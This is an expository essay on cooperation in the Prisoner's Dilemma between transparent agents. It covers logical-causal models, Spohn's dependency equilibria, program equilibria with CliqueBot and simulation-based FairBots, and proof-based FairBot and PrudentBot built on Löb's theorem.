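| my prediction → my action | I consult my prediction before I act | physical |
| your program → my copy of it | I read your program | physical |
| your rule ⇢ my prediction | I work out what your rule outputs | shared computation |

The row about reading describes a step inside the dashed arrow. I have to read your rule before I can predict you by working out what it does. If somebody swaps your program for another one before I read it, my prediction changes, and that is ordinary causation. If somebody tampers with your machine after I have read the program, my prediction stays the same. Once I have read it, nothing more passes between us, and my calculation agrees with yours for the same reason that the two calculators agree.

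What would it mean, then, to intervene on the rule at the tail of a dashed arrow? MacDermott and colleagues answer with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who have identical source code. Each knows that the code will compile into the same policy for both, but can find out what the policy does only by deciding. A causal model has to specify, for each variable, how to measure it and how to intervene on it, and "intervene on my policy" could mean two things. If it means tampering with the result of the compilation on my machine, yours is unaffected and the code is merely a common cause:

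my action ← my policy ← source code → your policy → your action.

If it means supposing that the code compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it, your policy changes along with mine:

my action ← my policy ⇢ your policy → your action.

MacDermott and colleagues call a graph of this second sort a *logical-causal* model. Nobody can carry out such an intervention in a laboratory, and they admit that there is no formal theory of how to find out its results. The direction of the dashed arrow also depends on who draws the graph. You would draw it from your policy to mine, and I would draw it from mine to yours. They mention that one could draw mutual causation between the policies instead, but they choose to model the situation from one player's point of view. The direction of a physical arrow doesn't depend on who draws the graph, so we should be careful about assuming that dashed arrows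 share all the properties of physical ones.

The graph of mutual prediction also avoids a loop only if the predictions are about rules. Suppose I can see your prediction of my action, and my rule is to do the opposite. Then no prediction of my action can be correct. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a player who defies a predictor in this way, and recommend treating a prediction as dependent on the player's decision rule, not on the decision. The predictor should predict what the player would do *on making a particular observation*. That prediction can be correct even for someone who always defies predictions.

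We can apply this to our game by letting each player predict how the other would act after predicting cooperation. A matcher does what they predict the other player will do, and an opposer does the opposite.

| I am | You are | I predict that you | You predict that I | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a matcher | a matcher | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate |
| a matcher | an opposer | defect | cooperate | both defect |
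| an opposer | an opposer | defect | defect | both cooperate |

Each pair of rules now has exactly one outcome, including the matcher and the opposer, whose promises no outcome could satisfy when we wrote them as formulas. However, the predictions don't always match what the players do. Two opposers each predict defection, which is what the other would do on predicting cooperation, but both then cooperate. The two matchers cooperate only because we had each ask what the other would do on predicting cooperation. If each had asked what the other would do on predicting defection instead, both would have predicted defection and defected. So a graph without a loop doesn't remove the old ambiguity between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because the outcome now depends on what the predictions are about.

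### Spohn's dependency equilibria

In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn first lets the two actions depend on each other, and only then asks what could cause this. He defines an equilibrium using a probability for each of the four outcomes. These probabilities represent beliefs about what the players will do, not the players randomizing their actions, and they allow any correlation between the two actions. For each of my actions, we calculate my average payoff *given that I take it*. The probabilities form a *dependency equilibrium* if every action I take with positive probability has the highest such average among my actions, and the same is true of you.

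With the payoff 1 + 2*b* − *a*, my average is

- 2 × P(B given A) if I cooperate,
- 1 + 2 × P(B given not-A) if I defect.

Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when P(B given A) exceeds P(B given not-A) by at least ½. In a Nash equilibrium our choices are independent, so the difference is 0 and defecting is better. For the two pupils of one teacher, the difference is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so cooperating averages 1.64 and defecting averages 1.36. But the pupils are not in a dependency equilibrium, because they defect half the time even though defecting has the lower average.

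A player who sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects must get the same average from both, so the difference has to be exactly ½. Here is one such equilibrium:

| | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **I defect** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Given that I cooperate, you cooperate with probability ¾, and my average payoff is 1.5. Given that I defect, you cooperate with probability ¼, and my average payoff is 1 + ½, also 1.5.

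This belongs to a family that Spohn gives for these payoffs. If each of us cooperates with probability *x*, we both cooperate with probability *x*(1 + *x*)/2 and both defect with probability (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2. Each of the two outcomes in which only one of us cooperates has probability *x*(1 − *x*)/2. A player's average payoff is 1 + *x*, whichever action they take. At *x* = 0 we both defect, and as *x* rises to 1 the probability that we both cooperate approaches 1 and the average payoff approaches 2 each.

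At *x* = 1 itself there is a technical problem. I never defect, so "your probability of cooperating given that I defect" would require dividing by zero. Spohn's official definition therefore asks for a sequence of distributions that give every outcome some probability and that come ever closer to the equilibrium. Suppose that we both defect with a small probability ε, that each lopsided outcome has the much smaller probability ε², and that otherwise we both cooperate. As ε shrinks, mutual cooperation becomes certain. Given that I cooperate, you almost certainly do too, and my average approaches 2. Given that I defect, you almost certainly defect too, and it approaches 1. Mutual cooperation therefore qualifies as a dependency equilibrium. (*Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that a stricter definition for such boundary cases would exclude some Nash equilibria, all of which Spohn's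 definition keeps in games of this size.)

The definition requires only that *some* suitable sequence exist. We could have given probability ε to the outcome where I alone defect, and ε² to each of the other two outcomes that involve defection. Then you would almost certainly cooperate given that I defect, and my expected payoff from defecting would be nearly 3. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for players who believe that if one of them defected, the other would probably be defecting as well, but the definition doesn't give them a reason to believe this.

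Dependency equilibria also don't protect a player from exploitation. In one equilibrium, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the outcome where I exploit you each have probability ⅓, so I average 2 and you average 1. But *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus with the same main title, proves that no player's average falls below what that player can guarantee alone, which in this game is 1, by defecting.

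Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium* also allows dependence between players, but it doesn't support cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, a mediator draws an outcome at random and tells each player only their own part in it, and the players are in equilibrium if neither gains by disobeying. Whatever the mediator tells me in a Prisoner's Dilemma, I get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, because my choice doesn't change your action. In Spohn's account, by contrast, when I consider defecting, I also revise what I expect you to do.

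This looks like a causal loop, and Spohn saw the problem at once. If you choose after seeing my action, yours depends on mine, but mine can't then depend on yours as well. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* he recalls that he first thought of these equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them. He later concluded that the loop appears only because the usual model of a game is too coarse. A player's action has a cause, namely the player's decision situation: their beliefs, desires and intentions. The usual model describes that situation but contains no node for it. Spohn adds the node and calls the result a *reflexive* decision model. The richer graph might look like this:

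my action ← my state of mind ← our shared past → your state of mind → your action.

This model has no loop and no arrow between the actions. Spohn and colleagues point out that the prisoners in the original story have long committed crimes together, and that being put in separate cells doesn't require them to give up the beliefs they formed together. This also answers the objection that no arrow may point to a variable I set. My action has no causes in the coarse model only because that model leaves them out.

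The richer model explains how our choices could be correlated. It doesn't make your action depend causally on mine, since a hypnotist who made me cooperate wouldn't change your state of mind. A critic can therefore accept all of Spohn's causal account and still say that I should defect, because our shared past is over by the time I act. Spohn replies that players are free to keep or break the entanglement of their decision situations, and that they defect if they break it. We need a decision theory, in addition to the graph, to determine whether a rational player should count the correlation in favour of cooperating.

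Spohn considers it too hasty to argue that similar players should cooperate because they will choose alike. He objects that the players also choose alike when both defect, that the argument leaves out causes, and that it is hard to apply when the players' situations differ. His own theory handles causes and asymmetric games better, but the first objection also applies to it, because mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium too. Spohn and colleagues observe that cooperation would be selected by a further rule to choose an equilibrium that no other improves on for both players, but they do not solve the general problem of choosing among equilibria.

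Two players can share a past without sharing a computation, or share a computation without sharing a past. Two old accomplices may hold entangled beliefs even though one reasons by careful calculation and the other by instinct. Their choices are then correlated through a common cause without being outputs of the same function. The human and the alien with the same method of deciding have no common past, but they must reach the same decision if they face the same problem and make no mistakes. A player who meets a stranger has no shared past to rely on, but may be able to read the stranger's program.

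## Checking the other player by matching or simulating its program

I have two simple ways to check a stranger's program before I cooperate. I can compare its text with one I trust, or I can run it and see what it does.

### Program games

In a *program game*, you and I each submit a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the two outputs determine our payoffs. We submit simultaneously, so I can't write my program in reply to yours, but my program can respond to yours when it runs. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither of us can gain by changing only our own program. Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in *Program equilibrium* (2004), although Preston McAfee had described such a game in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

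To act on the condition "if you cooperate", a program needs a test that it can finish running. A program that runs forever never picks an action, so the rules of the game must cover this case. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz allowed only "loop-free" programs. That paper instead allows loops and reduces the players' payoffs as computing time passes. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, suggests counting a program that never halts as a defector.

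Players who can read each other's code may still both defect. If you submit DefectBot, the most I can get is 1, and I get that by submitting DefectBot too, so a pair of DefectBots is an equilibrium.

### Matching the text

The simplest conditional program is CliqueBot:

> If the opponent's program is identical to this program, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

McAfee and J. V. Howard found it independently. LaVictoire and colleagues report that Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in recursion theory, the mathematics of what can be computed.

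To follow CliqueBot's instruction, a program needs to know what "this program" is. We could simply give every program access to its own file. Without that access, a program can't just contain a quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program that contains it. But it can quote part of itself and rebuild the rest:

> Let *t* be "…". Write "Let *t* be", then *t* in quotation marks, then *t* again. If the opponent's program is the text just written, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

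The dots stand for everything after the first sentence. Writing *t* in quotation marks reproduces the first sentence, and writing it again without them reproduces the rest, so the result is the whole program. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a *quine*. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that any computable rule can refer to its own code in this way.

Suppose you submit CliqueBot. If I submit an exact copy, we both cooperate and I get 2. If I submit anything else, your program defects, and I get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. I can't do better by submitting anything else, and neither can you, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. Their choices are also logically dependent in the strictest sense, because both programs carry out the same instructions on the same input.

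The test doesn't depend on what the opponent does, though, which makes it fragile. In Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that one extra space breaks the match. Rewording the program does too. If I write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and you write "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", our programs defect against each other even though we had the same idea. Strictly, they don't compute the same function, since each cooperates only with its own text. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that translating the program into another language has the same effect.

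One remedy is to give the program a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers must then anticipate each other, so people still make all the decisions about whom to trust. Two programs also can't each contain the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other. The programmers would need to describe the acceptable programs indirectly or use the quine trick again.

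Another remedy is to look for a sign that the opponent's program will cooperate, instead of requiring an exact match. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway. A looser check can recognize cooperative programs that CliqueBot's exact match misses, but it also accepts programs that only appear cooperative.

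An identity test can also enforce deals that are much less even than mutual cooperation. Suppose we each submit a program that checks for the other's exact text and defects if it finds anything else. If both texts match, yours always cooperates and mine cooperates 60% of the time. I average 1 + 2 − 0.6 = 2.4 and you average 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2. You can't do better by changing your program, because mine would then defect and leave you with at most 1.

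Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, known as a *folk theorem*. A program equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to, which is 1 in our game. So the identity test makes cooperation possible, but we still have to agree on which of many deals to write into our programs.

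### Conditioning on a device

A program can avoid the circular promises described earlier without comparing whole texts. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general way to define conditional commitments so that they always have an outcome.

Their example of what can go wrong involves two shops that each advertise an item for $500 but promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of selling prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. The contradiction arises because each price depends on the other shop's final price. If each advertisement instead contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's *posted* price, both shops post $500 and sell at $450.

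Kalai and colleagues call anything that selects a player's action in this way a *commitment device*. A device must specify an action for every device the opponent might choose, and it can't depend on the action that the opponent's device selects. Once we have each chosen a device, we can look up either action without first knowing the other.

In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a divorcing couple can hire lawyers who know each other's types. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. Either spouse can also do without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect. With our payoffs, I get:

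| My choice | You hire a flexible lawyer | You hire a tough lawyer | You cooperate without a lawyer | You defect without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate without a lawyer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect without a lawyer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer is at least as good as every other choice in every column, so we should both hire one, and then we both cooperate. This lawyer gets the payoffs we hoped the nested rule would give, including 3 against an unconditional cooperator. Hiring one also avoids the circularity that Holly Smith found in constrained maximisation, because a flexible lawyer needs to know only the other lawyer's type, not what the other lawyer expects.

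But the example assumes that lawyers can recognise types, which is the hard part for a program facing unfamiliar code. CliqueBot is one way to recognise a type, using a type that contains only its own source code.

The folk theorem in the paper's title establishes that any two-player game has a single set of devices whose equilibria produce every payoff pair the players could reach with coordinated randomisation, as long as each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. The devices are voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

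Coordinated randomisation adds to Tennenholtz's result by letting players reach higher average payoffs in some games. In one example, two players each choose to fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they toss a shared coin to decide who fights, they average 5 each. If each fights independently with the same probability, they can average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. Kalai and colleagues let the players build the shared coin into their devices through a *jointly controlled lottery*, in which both contribute to the random result and neither can bias it alone.

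Mutual cooperation in our Prisoner's Dilemma needs no lottery, so the more useful part of the paper is its definition of a device. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life.

### Running the program

My program can determine what yours would do by running it. The simplest version runs your program with mine as its input and copies the output. This plain simulator cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and differences in the spacing or wording of your code don't affect the result unless they change what your program does. If I had to publish my simulator before you wrote your program, you would do best to write one that cooperates with it.

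When two plain simulators meet, my program runs yours, which runs mine, and so on without end, so neither returns an answer. The simulations therefore reach neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection, although our two promises to match allowed both outcomes when written as formulas.

Peter Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, from his book *Artificial Morality* (1992), has a harder task, because it must find out how you would respond to defection as well as to cooperation. My program can try to do this without a regress by running yours against two simple stand-ins, CooperateBot and DefectBot. It cooperates if your program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

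This version of the test always finishes if your program finishes against the stand-ins, but it fails when my program plays a copy of itself. The copy defects against CooperateBot, as a reciprocal cooperator (unlike a simple matcher) should. My program therefore classifies the copy as not rewarding cooperation, and defects. The copy does the same to mine, and we get 1 each.

### A small chance of cooperating outright

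Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the plain simulator by adding one line. The new program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program as its input, and do whatever it does.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and we both submit this program. Mine probably runs yours, which probably runs mine, but each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The average chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 runs, the original and 19 nested simulations. About one chain in 170 is longer than 100 runs, but the chance that a chain never ends is zero. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so we both cooperate every time.

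Now suppose that you submit some other program, which cooperates against mine with probability *b*. My program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*b*, and your average payoff is

1 + 2(0.05 + 0.95*b*) − *b* = 1.1 + 0.9*b*.

If you always defect, you get 1.1, and if you always cooperate, you get 2. Anything in between gives you something in between, so you can't gain by changing your program. You also can't cooperate in my simulation and defect in the real game, because your program receives the same input in both and can't tell them apart. For general ε, your payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*b*, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever ε is no more than ½. (Oesterheld's limit is ⅔, because his payoffs are different.)

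A smaller ε gives less away to defectors but takes longer:

| ε | Average runs when two copies meet | DefectBot's payoff | My payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

The program is not strictly unexploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects. It resembles *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. Tit for tat also loses a little to an opponent that always defects, and Oesterheld proves that programs built from repeated-game strategies in this way inherit such properties.

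Our two programs can cooperate without having the same code or the same ε. Oesterheld's later note shows that only one of them needs a positive ε, so the grounded program also cooperates with a simulator whose ε is zero.

It also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 2 when it could have got 3. In the interview, Oesterheld is unsure how bad this is. If the "opponent" is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, cooperating is a waste. But a thoughtful opponent might have a reason to submit CooperateBot. The opponent could draw a program at random from a list. The first program is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. If my program defects against CooperateBot, I gain 1 when the opponent draws the first program and lose 2 when the opponent draws the second.

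### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study programs that can use each other's code only by running it. How much of Tennenholtz's folk theorem still holds for these programs depends on whether they have access to a shared source of random numbers.

With as few as three players, the original repair no longer ensures that the simulations stop. If each program simulates both of the others whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, each run starts nearly two new ones on average. When ε, the probability of cooperating outright, is 0.05, the probability that the process ever stops is at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5%.

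Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set the depth of its simulations in advance. The program reads through a sequence of random numbers until it finds one below ε, and the count is its "round" in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the programs in each earlier round by giving them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Programs in the first round act without simulating anyone, so the simulations end. The programs also have access to the full history of the imaginary game, not just one previous move.

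If these programs all read the same random sequence, they can sustain any payoffs that coordinated randomisation can reach, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit them to. If each program has only its own random numbers, they can't sustain some of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If one pirate defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others hire lawyers. Then everyone gets 9.

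Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four. Each of the other two can detect this in simulation at most three times in four, and without shared random numbers they detect it independently, so they both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of cases. The first pirate then averages 10.75, which is better than 10. Punishing her by defecting doesn't work either, as she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs of a very general kind can keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness.

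This limitation matters less for our game. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. My payoff, 1 + 2*b* − *a*, has this form. So their programs can sustain any pair of average payoffs above 1 that we could reach by randomising independently, including the unequal pair 2.4 and 1.2.

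### How each test fails

These are the average payoffs that each program earns in our game, with ε = 0.05:

| My program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain simulator | 2 | 1 | never finishes | never finishes |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |

CliqueBot is fast, can't be exploited, and doesn't need to understand the opponent's code. It is sufficient if the players can talk beforehand and agree on a file. But when CliqueBot meets a reworded copy of itself, both defect immediately, just as CliqueBot and DefectBot do, so someone who saw only the actions couldn't tell a formatting error from a hostile opponent.

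Simulation is better suited to programs written by people who have never spoken to each other. It also works on code that is too complicated to analyse, such as a large neural network, as long as we can run it. When it fails, the usual sign is a long running time. In one tournament that Filan entered, the organisers disqualified programs that ran for too long, and a rule like that would put a lower limit on ε. Occasional cooperation with a defector is harder to identify from a single game, because it could result from the 5% chance or from a mistake in the program.

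Nash equilibrium doesn't favour either test, since a pair of CliqueBots and a pair of ε-grounded FairBots are both in equilibrium, and each program earns 2. The argument for simulation is that a harmless change to a program shouldn't destroy cooperation. Oesterheld admits that this idea of robustness is still informal, partly because it isn't clear which changes count as harmless. For example, if you cooperate 95% of the time instead of always, it isn't obvious how much I should punish you.

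Filan objects that the ε-grounded program wastes computation. With a small ε, two copies call each other many times, although anyone who reads the code can see that the last run will cooperate and all the others will copy it. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise this pattern and skip the calls. The compiler would then work out what the opponent does by reasoning about its code, without running it.

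## Checking the other player by proof

A program can find out what its opponent does by searching for a proof, without running the opponent. The proofs here use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so "this program cooperates with that one" and "this sentence has a proof" both become claims about numbers, which PA can express. The notation □X means that X has a proof in PA. Levine distinguishes □X, a sentence within PA that can appear in further proofs, from "PA proves X", a claim we make about PA from outside.

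The repaired forum sentence had me cooperate if and only if I "expect" something, without defining "expect". Suppose I expect X exactly when X has a proof. The simple rule then becomes

A ⇔ □B.

Barasz and colleagues call a program with this rule *FairBot*. It searches for a proof that you cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. A real program would have to stop searching at some maximum proof length, but the rule is easier to analyse without a limit.

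FairBot is unexploitable if PA is *sound*, meaning that PA proves only true sentences. If I am FairBot and I cooperate, then PA proves that you cooperate (□B), so you do. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, which looks like the circle that Holly Smith found in constrained maximisation.

### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

Kurt Gödel had studied sentences that are equivalent to their own *un*provability, and showed that a strong enough system can neither prove nor refute them. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, recount the sequel. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, and in 1955 Martin Löb answered that such a sentence is always provable. His theorem in its general form is:

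**If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.**

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if X has a proof, then X", then PA also proves X. We would readily accept that any sentence with a proof is true, but PA can't prove this of every sentence.

Now suppose that two people write FairBots separately, perhaps in different programming languages. A says that mine cooperates with yours and B says that yours cooperates with mine. PA can prove each of these lines:

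1. □B → A, and □A → B. (These follow from the two programs' rules.)
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). (This combines the two halves of line 1.)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each.)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). (This follows from lines 3 and 2.)
5. A and B. (This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as X.)

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each search eventually finds such a proof, so both do cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof with his permission.

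The proof doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text, so differences in formatting don't matter. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots with different axioms still cooperate if each one's system includes everything provable in some common system, and that common system supports Löb's theorem and can verify that both include it. The two FairBots' systems may even contradict each other.

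Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. You already get 2, and you can't get 3 by submitting a different program because my FairBot is unexploitable.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because FairBot treats the two actions differently. It needs a proof to cooperate, but it defects by default. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study the mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the opponent defects. They prove, for their own proof system, that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps them in the outcome. Two CupodBots therefore defect against each other wherever two FairBots with the same search limit would cooperate. This matters to a player choosing between the programs, since both sound like reasonable versions of "I cooperate if you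 do".

### One solution instead of two

When we both promised to match, the formulas A ⇔ B and B ⇔ A had two solutions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The formulas A ⇔ □B and B ⇔ □A have only one. To see what excludes mutual defection, write ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and suppose that PA could settle on A and B both being false. It would then have to accept that ⊥ ⇔ □⊥, which amounts to saying that no contradiction has a proof. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, is that no sufficiently strong, consistent theory with a well-specified list of axioms can prove its own consistency. (Levine points out that this is Löb's theorem with ⊥ as X.)

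The general result is a fixed-point theorem. If a condition mentions A only inside □, perhaps along with other sentences, then some sentence satisfies A ⇔ (the condition), and PA proves that any two sentences satisfying it are equivalent. Barasz and colleagues use this to show that any two rules of this sort have exactly one outcome when played against each other.

### Evaluating rules level by level

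We can find that outcome by working out the truth values of A and B at a series of levels:

- At level 0, every sentence of the form □X is true.
- At any higher level, □X is true if X is true at *every* lower level, and otherwise false.

Within a level, the other symbols work as they do in an ordinary truth table. The values stop changing after finitely many levels, and if PA is sound, the final values show what the players do. PA proves a sentence about the match exactly when the sentence is true at every level.

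Level 0 looks strange because it represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, in which case everything has a proof. We may be sure that PA is consistent, but PA can't prove it, so its proofs have to allow for this possibility. Logicians call the levels *possible worlds* and the whole arrangement a *Kripke frame*.

For two FairBots, □A and □B are true at level 0, so A and B are true there. This makes □A and □B true at level 1, so A and B are true there too. The same step applies at each higher level, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem holds for the same reason. If □X → X is true at every level, then X is true at level 0, because □X is true there. That makes □X true at level 1, so X is true at level 1, and so on through all the levels.

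The method also handles the matcher and the opposer, whose promises, A ⇔ B and B ⇔ ¬A, could not both be kept. In the proof version, I cooperate if and only if I can prove that you cooperate, and you cooperate if and only if you can prove that I *defect*: A ⇔ □B and B ⇔ □¬A.

| Level | □B | A | □¬A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false | false |
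| 3 and above | false | false | false | false |

So we both defect. I defect because you don't cooperate and therefore, if PA is sound, there is no proof that you do. Your defection is more surprising, because you would cooperate if PA proved that I defect, and I do defect. But A is true at levels 0 and 1, so PA can't prove ¬A. The contradiction disappears because your rule now depends on a proof of my action, and I can defect without PA being able to prove it.

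Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program that evaluates such rules. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has since formalised these programs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify.

### The nested rule with a box

As a formula, the nested rule had no consistent answer against DefectBot, and a commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* ran into the same problem after proposing it as an algorithm. Putting the condition inside a box gives

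A ⇔ □(B ⇔ A),

or "I cooperate if and only if I can prove that you cooperate if and only if I do". The working below is an original derivation using Barasz and colleagues' method, not a result from their paper. Here are the values of A and B at levels 0 to 3, with T for true and F for false. They don't change after that.

| You | Your rule | A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperate | T T T T | T T T T | both cooperate |
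| DefectBot | always defect | T F F F | F F F F | both defect |
| FairBot | B ⇔ □A | T T T T | T T T T | both cooperate |
| The boxed nested rule | B ⇔ □(A ⇔ B) | T T T T | T T T T | both cooperate |
| An opposer | B ⇔ □¬A | T T F F | T F F F | both defect |
| A contrarian | B ⇔ ¬□A | T F F F | F F T T | only you cooperate |

In the second row, I cooperate at level 0 because everything has a proof there. You don't cooperate, so B ⇔ A is false at level 0. My condition is then false at every higher level, so I defect, which is the right answer.

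The last row shows that the rule no longer reduces to B. The contrarian cooperates unless it can prove that I cooperate. It ends up cooperating while I defect, so A and B have different values. The earlier cancellation relied on regrouping the letters in A ⇔ (B ⇔ A). We can't regroup them across a box, because the truth of □(B ⇔ A) doesn't depend only on whether A and B are true.

Two players with the boxed nested rule don't need Löb's theorem to cooperate. My condition is □(B ⇔ A) and yours is □(A ⇔ B). These are equivalent, so PA can prove that we will act alike without first proving what either of us will do. That proof satisfies both conditions, so we both cooperate. This is close to the old argument that similar players should cooperate because they will choose alike.

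The rule is also unexploitable if PA is sound. If I cooperate, PA proves B ⇔ A, so B ⇔ A is true. Since A is true, B is true too.

So far the boxed rule does everything Clippy wanted except defect against CooperateBot. The levels show why. If you have cooperated at every lower level, we have matched at all of them, so I cooperate. At the first level where you defect, I still cooperate, so we don't match, and I defect at every level after that. So A is true at a level exactly when B is true at every lower level, which is when □B is true by definition. A ⇔ □(B ⇔ A) therefore gives the same results as A ⇔ □B.

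The nested rule becomes FairBot when we put it in a box. Similarly, a general theorem by Barasz and colleagues shows that mentioning a player's own action inside a box adds nothing to that player's rule.

The longer forum sentence, in which I expect that you cooperate if and only if you expect me to, becomes A ⇔ □(B ⇔ □A), which also gives the same results as FairBot. It avoids the earlier problem, in which I cooperated because I was certain that you would defect and that you didn't expect me to cooperate. To be certain that you didn't expect me to cooperate, I would have to prove that A has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA proved that some sentence has no proof, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

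The box replaces "expect" but leaves the "if and only if" inside it unchanged. Against CooperateBot, both A and B are provable, so B ⇔ A is provable, even though your cooperation doesn't depend on mine. The response-function version of the rule would reveal this, because it also covers what you would do if I defected, while the boxed rule covers only the match that actually takes place.

### Why the actual match is not enough

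Barasz and colleagues prove that any rule based on a formula about the actual match also cooperates with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot, so a cleverer formula of this kind wouldn't help.

Let my rule be A ⇔ φ(B), where φ is any condition in which B appears only inside □. The proof compares two matches:

1. Against CooperateBot, B is provably true, so PA proves that I cooperate if and only if φ(true).
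2. Against FairBot, B is equivalent to □A, so PA proves that I cooperate if and only if φ(□A).
3. By assumption, PA proves that I cooperate with FairBot. It can therefore also prove □A, because it can check the proof that it has just found.
4. PA can now treat □A as simply true, so φ(□A) is equivalent to φ(true).
5. The conditions in lines 1 and 2 are therefore equivalent, and I cooperate with CooperateBot too.

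Once it is provable that I cooperate with FairBot, FairBot's cooperation is as certain as CooperateBot's. The two opponents differ only in what they would have done if I had acted differently, and my rule can't take that into account. We had the same problem when we tried to express the nested rule with formulas in A and B. Adding a box gives the rule a definite outcome, but still no information about what the opponent would have done.

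### PrudentBot

The information has to come from another match. *PrudentBot*, which Barasz and colleagues designed for this purpose, cooperates if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, which says that PA is consistent.

PrudentBot's second check uses DefectBot as a stand-in for PrudentBot if it defected. An earlier program based on Danielson's test used one stand-in for cooperating and another for defecting. It failed against its own copy because the copy defected against CooperateBot. PrudentBot avoids this problem by using the actual match, rather than a stand-in, for its first check.

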